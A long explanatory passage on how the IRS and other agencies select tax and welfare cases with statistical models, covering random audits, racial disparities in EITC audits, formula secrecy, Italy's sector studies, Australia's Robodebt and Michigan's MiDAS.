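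A no-change rate depends heavily on which audits it includes. GAO's overall rate was 22 percent, while the IRS reported rates of 8 to 15 percent for local audits closed in fiscal years 1992 to 1994. The IRS figures included audits that seldom end without a change, such as those of people who had not filed a return.

The rate also doesn't reflect the size of the change. In fiscal 2016, according to figures in TIGTA's 2019 report, field agents left 12 percent of DIF returns and 13 percent of randomly selected returns unchanged, so by this measure the score was hardly better than chance. But the random audits were comprehensive, and an examiner who checks a whole return will often find some small mistake. The random audits found an average of $6,882 per return, while DIF audits, together with a smaller group of miscellaneous cases, found $33,771.

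This also helps explain why tax audits find a problem in flagged returns so much more often than follow-up on the M-score or F-score would. Small errors on tax returns are common and large accounting frauds are rare, so the base rate is much higher for tax audits. A no-change rate of 12 percent therefore does not mean that 88 percent of the flagged taxpayers had done something serious.

### Models that look for unusual lines

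The DIF formulas depend on the results of past audits. Several newer IRS models instead identify unusual figures among the current year's returns. The clearest example is the Line Anomaly Recommender, which covers corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million. The IRS has used it since March 2021 to find suitable returns for new examiners.

The model estimates how the lines on a return usually relate to one another, using all the returns in a size class. It then estimates every line of each return and compares the estimate with the amount the company reported. A larger difference gives the line a higher risk score. The model also scores the return as a whole.

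This resembles the auditor's method of comparing a reported figure with an expected one. Suppose a company's other figures suggest repair costs of $1.2 million, but it reports $4 million. The company may have wrongly deducted the full cost of a new building at once instead of spreading it over many years, as the law requires, or it may have had to repair damage from a bad storm. The model can't tell which explanation is right, so someone has to ask the company.

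A model of this kind does not need audit results, which take more than a year on average for such companies, and it could detect a scheme that no examiner has seen. But it has weaknesses that an auditor would recognize. All the figures on a return come from the taxpayer, so a company that understates its sales and costs in proportion may look normal. If most companies make the same mistake, the mistake becomes part of the expectation. An honest company with an unusual business may also get a high score every year.

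Staff then review the selected returns without seeing the model's scores. This probably helps them judge independently, for the same reason that auditors should write down an expectation before seeing the client's figure. But reviewers also don't learn which line looked odd and may have to find it again.

There is little evidence on how well the model works. The IRS tested it against past audits but did not run a randomized trial before using it. In fiscal years 2015 to 2018, nearly 50 percent of audits of corporate returns chosen by an older formula ended in no change, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Yet when TIGTA reviewed the model in 2025, the responsible division had no specific data on the audits the model had led to.

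The IRS also tested a model that selects individual returns by adding up the unusual lines. It is based on the assumption that people who misstate their returns will report too little income or too many expenses, so a difference in one direction can count as more suspicious than the same difference in the other. In a pilot, audits selected by the model produced more additional tax per hour but also had a higher no-change rate. As of May 2025, the IRS had not decided whether to adopt it. The model may be an improvement if the agency's main aim is revenue, but more people who filed honestly would be audited.

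TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and improve all these models, and the agency agreed, subject to staffing. Staff cuts may make this difficult. IRS officials told GAO in its 2026 review that the cuts would mean fewer audits, and so less data to train new models or update old ones.

### The audits of 82 large partnerships

The first results for one of the newer models look bad. The model helps the IRS choose which very large partnerships to audit. Partnerships pay no income tax but pass their profits and losses on to their partners. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), the agency wanted help because the number of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from 140,577 in tax year 2011 to 334,686 in tax year 2023, while the share it audited fell from 2.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

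The model analyzed 282,884 returns for tax year 2021 and identified 1,617 for consideration. This step mainly picked out the largest partnerships, so being identified did not imply wrongdoing. The model also checked for anomalies, such as unusually high expenses, and specialists advised on which transactions were risky. The IRS chose 150 returns from a range of industries for closer review and selected 78 for audit. It later added four because of related transactions, for a total of 82. These partnerships averaged more than $10 billion in assets.

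By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases, and 33 of them, or 92 percent, ended with no change. The other three closed either with an adjustment or without an examination. Examiners were still working on 43 cases and had not started on three.

Timing may partly explain this. IRS managers told TIGTA that audits without a change tend to close sooner, because an examiner who finds a problem has to calculate the correction and may have to argue about it. The first 36 cases therefore probably have a higher no-change rate than the remaining 46 will. The final rate could range from about 40 percent, if all 46 end with a change, to about 96 percent, if none do.

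However, timing is unlikely to explain everything. The no-change rate for partnerships of all sizes was itself high, at 47 percent for tax year 2021. For the program's final rate to be near that, about 40 of its 46 remaining cases would have to result in changes.

Another explanation is that examiners missed real problems. A large partnership can have hundreds of thousands of partners, some of which are partnerships themselves, so an examiner may have to trace a transaction through many layers. If time runs out first, the audit may end with no change even though the return was wrong. In the terms used for auditors, the flag was right but the follow-up failed. Staff losses probably made this worse, as the IRS unit for partnerships and similar businesses lost more than 20 percent of its 1,079 employees during 2025.

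When examiners find errors in complex partnerships' returns, the amounts are large. TIGTA cites a study with IRS participation that found average adjustments eight times as high as in audits of large corporations. The IRS recovered about $20 for every dollar it spent on the partnership audits. This suggests that complex partnerships' returns contain errors worth finding, but not that these 82 returns did.

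The selection may also have been poor. A very large partnership may look unusual only because its business is unusual, and the IRS did not run a pilot before using the model. TIGTA reasonably concluded that the agency may need to refine its selection further, but the no-change rate alone is not enough to distinguish poor selection from weak audits.

A comparison group could help show whether the model is useful. If the same teams audited some large partnerships that the model had rated low-risk and found problems just as often, the model would not have improved selection. The IRS has begun to review a sample of returns in which the model identified no risk. A second team of specialists could also re-examine a few of the 33 unchanged cases. If that team found large errors, the audits would be more at fault than the selection.

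### The 483 letters that led to no audits

Another IRS project used a simpler check to flag partnerships. The totals on a partnership's balance sheet at the end of one year should match those at the start of the next, and a partnership whose totals differ must attach an explanation. In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships with discrepancies and asked them to correct the balance sheet or explain the discrepancy. They did not have to reply, but failing to reply or giving a poor answer could lead to an audit.

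Each flag came from a discrepancy on the return itself rather than from a statistical estimate, although the discrepancy might have been a bookkeeping error with no effect on anyone's tax. The IRS accepted the replies of 138 partnerships and rejected those of 182, mostly for lack of evidence or documents. Another 163 did not reply. In all, 345 partnerships, or 71 percent, gave no satisfactory explanation.

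The IRS audited none of them as a result. It had planned for two agents to review each reply at the same time, but it had too few staff, so the second agent had to wait for the first to finish. The agency generally has three years from filing to complete an audit, and it usually won't start one with less than 12 months left. The partnerships had filed the returns in 2022, so time was already short when officials cancelled the audits in April 2024. Officials also wanted the staff for higher-priority work, including the program for the largest partnerships.

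TIGTA judged that the letters had effectively identified returns worth examining, but that the slow review had wasted the time available for audits. It also considered the outcome unfair to partnerships that had spent time and money replying, while those that ignored the letter faced no audit for doing so.

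## Why tax agencies also audit at random and keep their formulas secret

The IRS wrote to the 483 partnerships because their balance sheets did not match from one year to the next. It could learn nothing from their replies about partnerships whose balance sheets did match, some of which may have owed far more. Any agency that chooses audits by score has this problem, because it learns the correct tax only for the returns it examines. The IRS therefore audits some returns at random. It also keeps its formulas secret, so that taxpayers can't work out how to get a low score.

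### What an agency misses when it audits only high scorers

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 returns and gives 5,000 of them a high score. It audits 1,000 of those and none of the other 95,000, and finds 600 misstated returns. Two very different situations could produce this result.

| | Low scorers are mostly honest | Many low scorers hide income |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated returns found in 1,000 audits of high scorers | 600 | 600 |
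| Misstated returns among the 95,000 low scorers | 4,750 | 28,500 |
| Misstated returns in total | 7,750 | 31,500 |
| Misstated returns expected in 200 random audits of low scorers | 10 | 60 |

The agency's records would be the same in both cases, although misstated returns are four times as common in the second. Taxpayers with low scores might be using a scheme that became popular after the agency built its score. If the agency updates the score using only the audits it chose by score, it will keep ranking these returns low and may never discover the scheme. A reader who followed up only the odd-looking reports from AI developers could likewise miss misstatements in reports that look normal.

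With 200 random audits of low scorers, the agency could easily tell the two cases apart. But auditing 200 more high scorers instead would have found about 120 misstated returns, so the agency gives up some revenue to learn this.

Selection can also make the unaudited returns look worse than they are. Erard (2002), in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, gives the example of an agency that flags every return claiming more than $1,000 in gifts to charity. Half of these returns have valid receipts attached, so a reviewer sends only the other half for audit. Examiners find that the audited taxpayers overstated their gifts by 25 percent on average. An analyst who doesn't know about the receipts might wrongly apply the 25 percent to all the flagged returns.

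Erard and Jonathan Feinstein of Yale developed a statistical correction for this that jointly estimates how likely the agency was to audit each return and how much tax the return misstated. For estate tax returns filed in 1992, the method suggested that the 17 percent of returns that were audited accounted for 34 percent of the missing tax. The correction is useful when an agency has no random audits, but it depends on assumptions about the unaudited returns that the agency could test only by auditing some of them.

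### From 50,000 random audits to 1,500

The IRS's earlier program of random audits was the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program (TCMP). Every two or three years, examiners went through about 50,000 individual returns line by line. People who claimed to be married had to produce their marriage certificates, according to Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article.

The last TCMP survey of individuals covered returns for 1988. Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* explains that the IRS tried three times in the 1990s to run another, but could not win the support of Congress and other groups, many of which thought the audits too burdensome. From 1993 to 2005, the agency therefore scored returns with formulas based on the 1988 returns.

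The replacement, the National Research Program (NRP), began with 46,007 returns for tax year 2001. To reduce the burden, examiners first compared each return with information the IRS already had and accepted about 6 percent without an audit. They still chose a face-to-face audit for 89 percent.

These audits gave the IRS a base rate, which it could not have learned from high-scoring returns alone. About 40 percent of taxpayers had understated what they owed, 8 percent had overstated it, and 52 percent had got it right. When the IRS counted differences of up to $100 as accurate, the share of understated returns fell to 32 percent.

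The IRS uses the results mainly to update its selection models and to estimate both improper payments of tax credits and the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) shows how far the sample has shrunk since 2001.

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 45,000 | First NRP sample |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | The IRS began to combine three years of data |
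| 2016 | 3,400 | Only returns needed for estimates of improper payments |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half chosen with a new method |
| 2020 | 1,500 | New method only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | New method only; 2,500 chosen for high predicted tax changes |

The IRS attributes the cuts to declining resources. Random audits are expensive because they cover nearly the whole return, and they usually find much less additional tax than audits chosen by DIF score. They also take up the time of many people who did nothing wrong.

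Cutting a simple random sample from 14,000 returns to 1,500 would roughly triple the sampling error. IRS officials expect the new method to make better use of each audit, but they acknowledged to GAO that the overall estimate of the tax gap will become less certain.

### Income that the examiners also miss

Even a line-by-line audit doesn't find everything. The IRS corrects for this by comparing examiners. If the best examiner finds $2,000 of hidden income on a certain type of return and another finds $1,000 on similar returns, the IRS assumes the second examiner missed about half. It then raises all the results to the level a hypothetical best examiner would have reached.

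For tax years 2014 to 2016, this correction raised the estimate of tax lost each year through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. For people who run their own businesses, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the corrected figure is too high or too low. The correction misses any scheme that no examiner can detect. If some examiners treat legitimate deductions as errors, the correction multiplies their mistakes. The IRS can't easily test the method by sending a second examiner, because it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

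One pilot suggests that the examiners who conduct random audits miss some problems in the returns of very rich people. These examiners and specialists in wealthy taxpayers separately reviewed returns with income above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different issues. Random audits still provide much better evidence about low-scoring returns than no audits, but they measure only the problems examiners can find, which may be well short of the total.

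### Audits that raise revenue and measure the tax gap

The IRS normally keeps its random audits separate from those meant to collect tax. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at the IRS, examined whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

Researchers treated the random audits for 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population, because the correct tax for those returns was known. For each year, a computer selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns, received the audit results after a delay, and estimated the average tax change for the population. The researchers repeated this 20 times with different subsets of the data.

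| How the computer chose | Tax found | Average error (bias) of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted tax change | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly the highest predictions, with some random choices | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

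Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, but the resulting population estimate was off by 16 percent on average. Adding a small random sample removed more than half of this error and cost little revenue.

The weighted lottery is the researchers' own method. It sorts returns into groups by predicted tax change and draws more often from the riskier groups, but every return keeps a known chance of selection. The estimate corrects for these uneven chances by counting a return with a 1 in 10 chance as 10 returns and one with a 1 in 500 chance as 500, which makes it right on average. But one large evader drawn from a rarely sampled group can distort a whole year's figure, which helps explain the wide spread between runs.

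Henderson and colleagues prefer the lottery because government agencies often need unbiased estimates. For a single year, the mixed method looks better, since its bias and spread together imply a typical error of about 10 percent, compared with 31 percent for the lottery. But the mixed method's bias could be larger in a year when taxpayers behave differently, and the agency would have no guarantee against that.

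The IRS has been trying a similar approach. For tax year 2019, it chose 4,000 returns with its traditional method and 4,000 with the help of machine-learned predictions of risk. Of the second 4,000, it drew 1,500 at random from groups formed partly by how much the model could learn from them, and chose the other 2,500 for their high predicted change in tax. Of these two selections, only the random draw gave every return a chance of being chosen.

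Comparing the two methods could have been informative, but the IRS dropped the traditional one after that year, before the results were complete. GAO found that the agency had no written plan for evaluating the new method and had set no targets for it. The new sample also includes fewer than 500 returns a year that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), down from more than 2,500. By December 2025, the IRS had implemented only two of the 16 recommendations in this report and two related ones, according to GAO's 2026 review of the agency's AI. The IRS's research division had by then lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time.

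### How the choice of target led to more audits of Black taxpayers

The EITC, a credit for working people with low incomes, is *refundable*, meaning the IRS pays it even to people who owe no tax. Random audits of people who claimed it helped researchers explain a racial disparity that the agency's ordinary audits could not have explained.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is a range because the IRS does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighborhoods. The disparity was much larger among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) than among everyone else.

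The researchers then used random audits to simulate other ways of selecting EITC returns. In each simulation, they selected about 1.45 percent of the returns, the share that the IRS actually audited.

| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
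| Largest actual overclaim of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax reversed the disparity. Credits often depend on children, so a search for large overclaims mostly finds people who wrongly claimed a child. Examiners found such errors on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of others'. One likely reason is that unmarried partners who live together can't claim each other's children, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

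A taxpayer can't overclaim more than the maximum credit, but there is no such limit on how much business income someone can hide. The largest amounts of underreported tax therefore mostly came from people whose businesses earned far more than they reported, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

Prediction errors widened the gap between the two audit rates from about 1.1 percentage points, when the computer used the true amounts of overclaimed credits, to 1.75 when it used predicted amounts. Elzayn and colleagues also found that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims were more likely to lack information about the father for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

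The IRS has a practical reason to look for overclaimed credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs it about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. But the researchers calculated that targeting all underreporting would find much more in extra tax than it would add in costs. In the short term, the IRS would probably have to do fewer of these audits, because they take more time and skill.

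The explanation is persuasive, although the evidence for it is partly indirect. The researchers had access to details of the IRS's selection process but could not publish them, so they relied on public descriptions of the process's aims and on the close match between the IRS's actual selections and the simulated search for overclaimed credits. The IRS's own research has also confirmed racial disparities in its audits.

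The IRS's main measure of success, the no-change rate, could have hidden the problem. This rate is the share of audits that end without a change to the return. When someone doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS usually disallows the credit and counts the audit as a change, which improves the rate even though nobody has established that the claim was wrong. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) warns that an agency that plans audits from past results could end up selecting people who tend not to reply. GAO recommended leaving unanswered audits out of the rate, and the IRS agreed.

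### Why the IRS keeps its formulas secret

Section 6103 of the US tax code, which covers the confidentiality of tax information, allows the IRS to withhold its standards for selecting returns for audit, and the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

Hiniker's example of the DIF score shows how disclosure could do this. Reporting $210 on one line scored 5 points, but reporting $301 scored only 0.96. Someone who had earned $400 and planned to report $210 could instead report $301, hiding $99 with a much lower chance of an audit. If many people did this, $301 would no longer be a sign of honesty, and the IRS would need new random audits to correct the formula.

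Secrecy matters less when the taxpayer can't control the evidence. Taxpayers know that the IRS compares the wages they report with their employers' reports, but the check still works because understating wages is pointless if the employer has reported them correctly.

### What happens when taxpayers know the cutoff

A public audit rule can still deter cheating. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, studied an agency that announces a cutoff and audits everyone who reports income below it and nobody else.

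Suppose the cutoff is $50,000 and the tax rate is 20 percent. Someone who earned $30,000 reports it truthfully, because an audit is certain. Someone who earned $90,000 reports $50,000, which saves $8,000 in tax, but goes no lower because a lower report would be audited. The agency audits only people who told the truth, so its no-change rate is 100 percent. The audits still keep the person who earned $90,000 from reporting $30,000, though an inspector might conclude from the no-change rate that the selection was useless.

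Reinganum and Wilde showed that, under their assumptions, a cutoff is never worse than auditing at random and can be better. They compared the cost of getting people to pay, not what the agency learns from its audits, so their result is not an argument against the NRP.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. An audit must reveal the taxpayer's true income, and the agency must carry out every audit it has announced, even though it expects to find nothing. The IRS audits too few returns to credibly threaten everyone below a useful cutoff. Reinganum and Wilde later built a model with Michael Graetz in which the agency chooses its audits only after seeing the returns, which is closer to what the IRS does.

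Some countries do disclose part of their rules. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) list Australia, Greece, Mexico, France and Israel among them.

### Letters that warned of an audit

Two experiments tested how people respond when they learn that an audit is likely. In the first, 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers in Minnesota received a letter in 1995 saying that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod compared them with similar people who did not get the letter (*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*).

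People with low and middle incomes paid more tax on average after the warning. The increase was much larger among those with more opportunity to evade. It was not statistically significant among people who had no income from self-employment or farming and did not pay estimated tax in installments. According to the Minnesota Department of Revenue, people in certain small, especially responsive groups reported up to $8,000 more income.

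The tax that high earners reported instead fell sharply relative to the comparison group. An earlier version of the study, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), suggests that these taxpayers may see an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects to bargain with an examiner has a reason to start with a low figure, especially if the examiner is unlikely to find everything. This would violate the cutoff model's assumption that an audit reveals the truth.

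The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The department described high earners' reactions as mixed, with some responding positively. High incomes also vary widely from year to year, so a few people could change the average a lot.

The Danish experiment, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010), was much larger, with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The Danish tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent warning letters to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters led people to report more of the income that no third party had reported for them, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. The study also found that people evaded tax on only about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties did report.

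The two experiments suggest that an agency can improve reporting by telling people that an audit is likely. Neither tested the effect of publishing a formula, because the letters did not explain how to avoid an audit.

### Secrecy and accountability

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the exact weights and cutoffs, because taxpayers could immediately use them to avoid audits. Its main drawback is that outsiders can't check whether the formula is accurate or fair. Elzayn and colleagues needed confidential data to investigate the racial disparity. GAO, which also had inside access, found that some risk scores in the IRS's main system for selecting returns that claim refundable credits varied by sex and had not been updated since 2001.

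Much of the IRS's newer work is also hidden. As of June 2025, it had 126 active uses of AI and could leave 65 of them out of public reports because they were sensitive or were research projects. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but it makes critics depend heavily on official inspectors, and the IRS can be slow to carry out the inspectors' recommendations.

The IRS could keep its formulas secret and still disclose what each model is designed to predict, publish audit rates and results for different groups, and let more outside researchers test the models under confidentiality rules. Disclosing what the models predict would give evaders some help by showing them which errors the agency cares about most. But the choice between looking for overclaimed credits and looking for all unpaid tax largely determined whom the IRS audited, and the public can't debate that choice without knowing about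 it.

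## When a statistical estimate was treated as proof

The DIF score uses only what a taxpayer reported. An examiner can also estimate income from how the taxpayer lives, though US law restricts this method. Suppose a roofer reports income of $45,000 but spends $70,000 that year on a mortgage, school fees and a boat. The other $25,000 may have come from unreported cash jobs, or from savings, a loan or a parent.

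In 1998 Congress added section 7602(e) to the tax code. It bars the IRS from using "financial status or economic reality examination techniques" to find hidden income unless the agency has "a reasonable indication that there is a likelihood of such unreported income" (PolicyRisk, *Internal Revenue Code*). The examiner first needs some other sign of hidden income, such as a customer's record of a payment missing from the return.

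It was unclear what this allowed. *Memoirs of the last century*, on the blog Procedurally Taxing, repeats the legal test and adds, "Whatever that means." Fiore's *IRS discusses financial status audit techniques* reports that agents asked whether they could still drive past a taxpayer's house or search property records before they had any such indication. An IRS legal memo discusses agents who requested bank records at the first interview even when a preliminary comparison of cash received and spent supported the reported income.

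A financial auditor starts with an estimate and then looks for evidence, but under section 7602(e) the IRS needs some evidence before it can make the estimate. The rule probably protects some evaders, because cash income often leaves no trace except in what people buy. But questions about a family's spending are intrusive, and an honest roofer may struggle to prove that the money they spent came from ten years of savings.

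### Italy's sector studies

Italy relied on estimates much more heavily. A 1993 law required the finance ministry to prepare *sector studies*, which estimated how much revenue a small business in a given trade should have. Officials had to consult trade bodies and study representative samples of taxpayers, and a commission of experts advised on whether each study matched real conditions in the trade. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fontana* (2018) describes the legislation.

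For each trade, officials grouped businesses that worked in similar ways, then used regression to estimate how each group's revenue usually depended on inputs such as staff, equipment and purchases. Owners entered their own figures for these inputs in free software, which showed the expected revenue before they filed a return.

Suppose that the study for hair salons, with invented weights, adds €25,000 for an owner who works full time, 1.3 times the wages of the staff and 2.5 times the cost of supplies. A salon that pays €40,000 in wages and €8,000 for supplies has an expected revenue of:

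€25,000 + 1.3 × €40,000 + 2.5 × €8,000 = €97,000

The owner reports €80,000, a shortfall of €17,000. The tax office could claim income tax on the shortfall, as well as value added tax (VAT) at the salon's average rate. At 22 percent, the VAT would be €3,740. But the owner may have been ill for three months, or a competitor may have opened next door.

The law required the office to invite the taxpayer to a meeting before issuing an assessment. But it also allowed an assessment based on "serious inconsistencies" between reported revenue and the study's estimate, and offices and taxpayers disagreed about how much a shortfall alone proved.

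In December 2009, Italy's highest court for tax cases, the Court of Cassation, ruled that a shortfall alone could not support an assessment. The estimate counted as evidence only through the meeting with the owner, and an assessment was void if the tax office had not invited the owner to one. The office also had to explain why the study suited the particular business and why it rejected the owner's objections. If the owner ignored the invitation, however, the office could rely on the estimate alone.

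### The Fontana case

The European Court of Justice considered the studies in 2018. The Italian tax office had sent Fortunata Silvia Fontana a bill for 2010 based on the study for accountants and tax consultants. Fontana argued that she mainly advised on human resources, which had a separate study, and that the estimate did not reflect her firm's actual income. The provincial court in Reggio Calabria found no firm evidence for the first argument but asked the European court whether a state could charge VAT on estimated revenue.

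The European court answered that it could, under several conditions. Only a significant difference may start the procedure, and the study must be correct, reliable and up to date. The difference creates a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning the office may treat the estimate as right until the taxpayer provides evidence against it. The taxpayer must be able to challenge the study's accuracy and its relevance to their business, explain why a low figure is true, and deduct the VAT they paid on their purchases.

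The court added that when a taxpayer has to prove a negative, for instance that a salon did not have more customers, the state must not set the standard of proof too high. The court thought the Italian system appeared to meet these conditions but left the final check to the court in Reggio Calabria.

### Firms that reported the expected figure

Many owners matched the estimate because they could see it before filing. DiGregorio and Paradisi examined the returns of Italian small businesses and found that reported revenue clustered at the estimated amount.

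This shows that the estimates changed what firms reported, but not that the reports became more accurate. A salon that earned €130,000 could report €97,000 and look normal. The owner who really earned €80,000 might also report €97,000 and pay tax on €17,000 they never earned, because this cost less than hiring an accountant and disputing the estimate. The tax office would never learn that its estimate was too high, since the return would raise no flag. Owners could also lower the expected figure by leaving supplies or staff off the form.

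Italy replaced the studies with *synthetic indices of fiscal reliability*, starting with returns for 2018. Each business now gets a score from 1 to 10. A high score brings benefits, such as less paperwork for tax credits and a shorter period in which the office can reopen a return, while a low score helps the office choose whom to examine. Firms can still raise their score by declaring extra income, so they probably still feel pressure to report the expected figure. But the score no longer gives the office an amount of missing revenue to tax, so it works more like the DIF score.

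### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly reported too little income from work. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit for each fortnight depended on what they earned in it. The tax office held only totals for longer periods, usually a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme compared the two:

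1. The agency took a person's wages for the year from tax records.
2. It divided them equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It looked for fortnights in which this average exceeded the earnings the person had reported.
4. It invited the person to prove that they had not underreported.
5. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment of the benefits it attributed to the supposed extra income.

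This example uses simplified benefit rules. Amounts are in Australian dollars, as they are throughout the Robodebt case. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Someone is unemployed from July to December, truthfully reports no earnings and receives the full $500 each fortnight. In January, they start a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and by the end of the tax year in June they have earned $26,000.

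| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | None |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $500 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | Not relevant |
| Supposed overpayment | $450 | None |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt comes to $5,850, although the person owes nothing. The error arises because the benefit depended on when the person earned the income, which averaging gets wrong. Averaging still gets the annual total exactly right, which may have made the method look more reliable than it was.

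If the employer had recorded the January start date, the system could have spread the wages over the correct months, but a start date would not have helped a casual worker with irregular shifts. A waiter who earns $2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the method counts $1,000 of unreported income in the fortnight without work.

Such patterns were common among the people the scheme affected. About three quarters of them received Newstart or Youth Allowance. According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, only 20 to 40 percent of people on these benefits had earnings while they received them. Any wages the others had in the same tax year could well have come from months when they were off benefits.

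### Proving that a debt was wrong

The scheme in effect moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The agency went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a former waiter might have had to find five-year-old payslips, perhaps from a restaurant that had closed, to show no earnings in a particular fortnight.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people under the scheme, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

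Outside scrutiny of the scheme failed. After heavy criticism, the agency paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the agency resumed it. Yet the social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another had misled the department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for ministers. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated, and judged that it lacked enough admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

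In September 2019, the government's senior lawyer advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. Two months later, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020, it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry.

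The cancellations do not provide an error rate, because the government cancelled these debts as a group. Some recipients had probably been overpaid, but nobody had to work out which ones. The inquiry did find that the method was frequently inaccurate. In its preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

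Compensating the victims took much longer than the scheme lasted. In June 2026, a federal judge approved a further settlement that includes $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). It adds to an earlier $112 million agreement, which did not account for evidence that the inquiry later uncovered. By June 2026, the scheme had cost the government more than $2.4 billion. The payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed a bill in September to protect the payments, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

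### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan made a similar calculation but inferred dishonesty as well as a debt. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes the process in detail.

MiDAS compared each person's benefits with the wages employers reported for each quarter. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks of the quarter, a method known as *income spreading*. It then flagged anyone who had received both benefits and wages in that quarter.

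Suppose a warehouse worker earns $1,300 a week for seven weeks, loses the job, and receives $362 a week in benefits for the remaining six. The quarter's wages are $9,100, which MiDAS spreads as $700 a week. This is too much for someone to qualify for benefits, so all six payments look improper:

- The supposed overpayment is 6 × $362 = $2,172.
- The penalty for fraud, at four times an overpayment of $500 or more, is $8,688.
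- The total bill is $10,860, and unpaid amounts grow by 1 percent a month.

The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Actual notices contain the same arithmetic. MiDAS recorded that one woman had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and billed her for $4,706 in benefits plus a penalty of $18,824. She later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case shows how the calculation was done but is not an example of a false accusation.

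### How silence became fraud

MiDAS sent each flagged person a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. It treated anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, as having committed fraud. It did the same with anyone who chose "I needed the money" as the reason, even if they also answered that they had not intended to mislead the agency.

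Many people did not know they had to reply. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to people who had stopped receiving benefits long before. People who had chosen electronic messages got an email that told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the system kept sending more to the same address.

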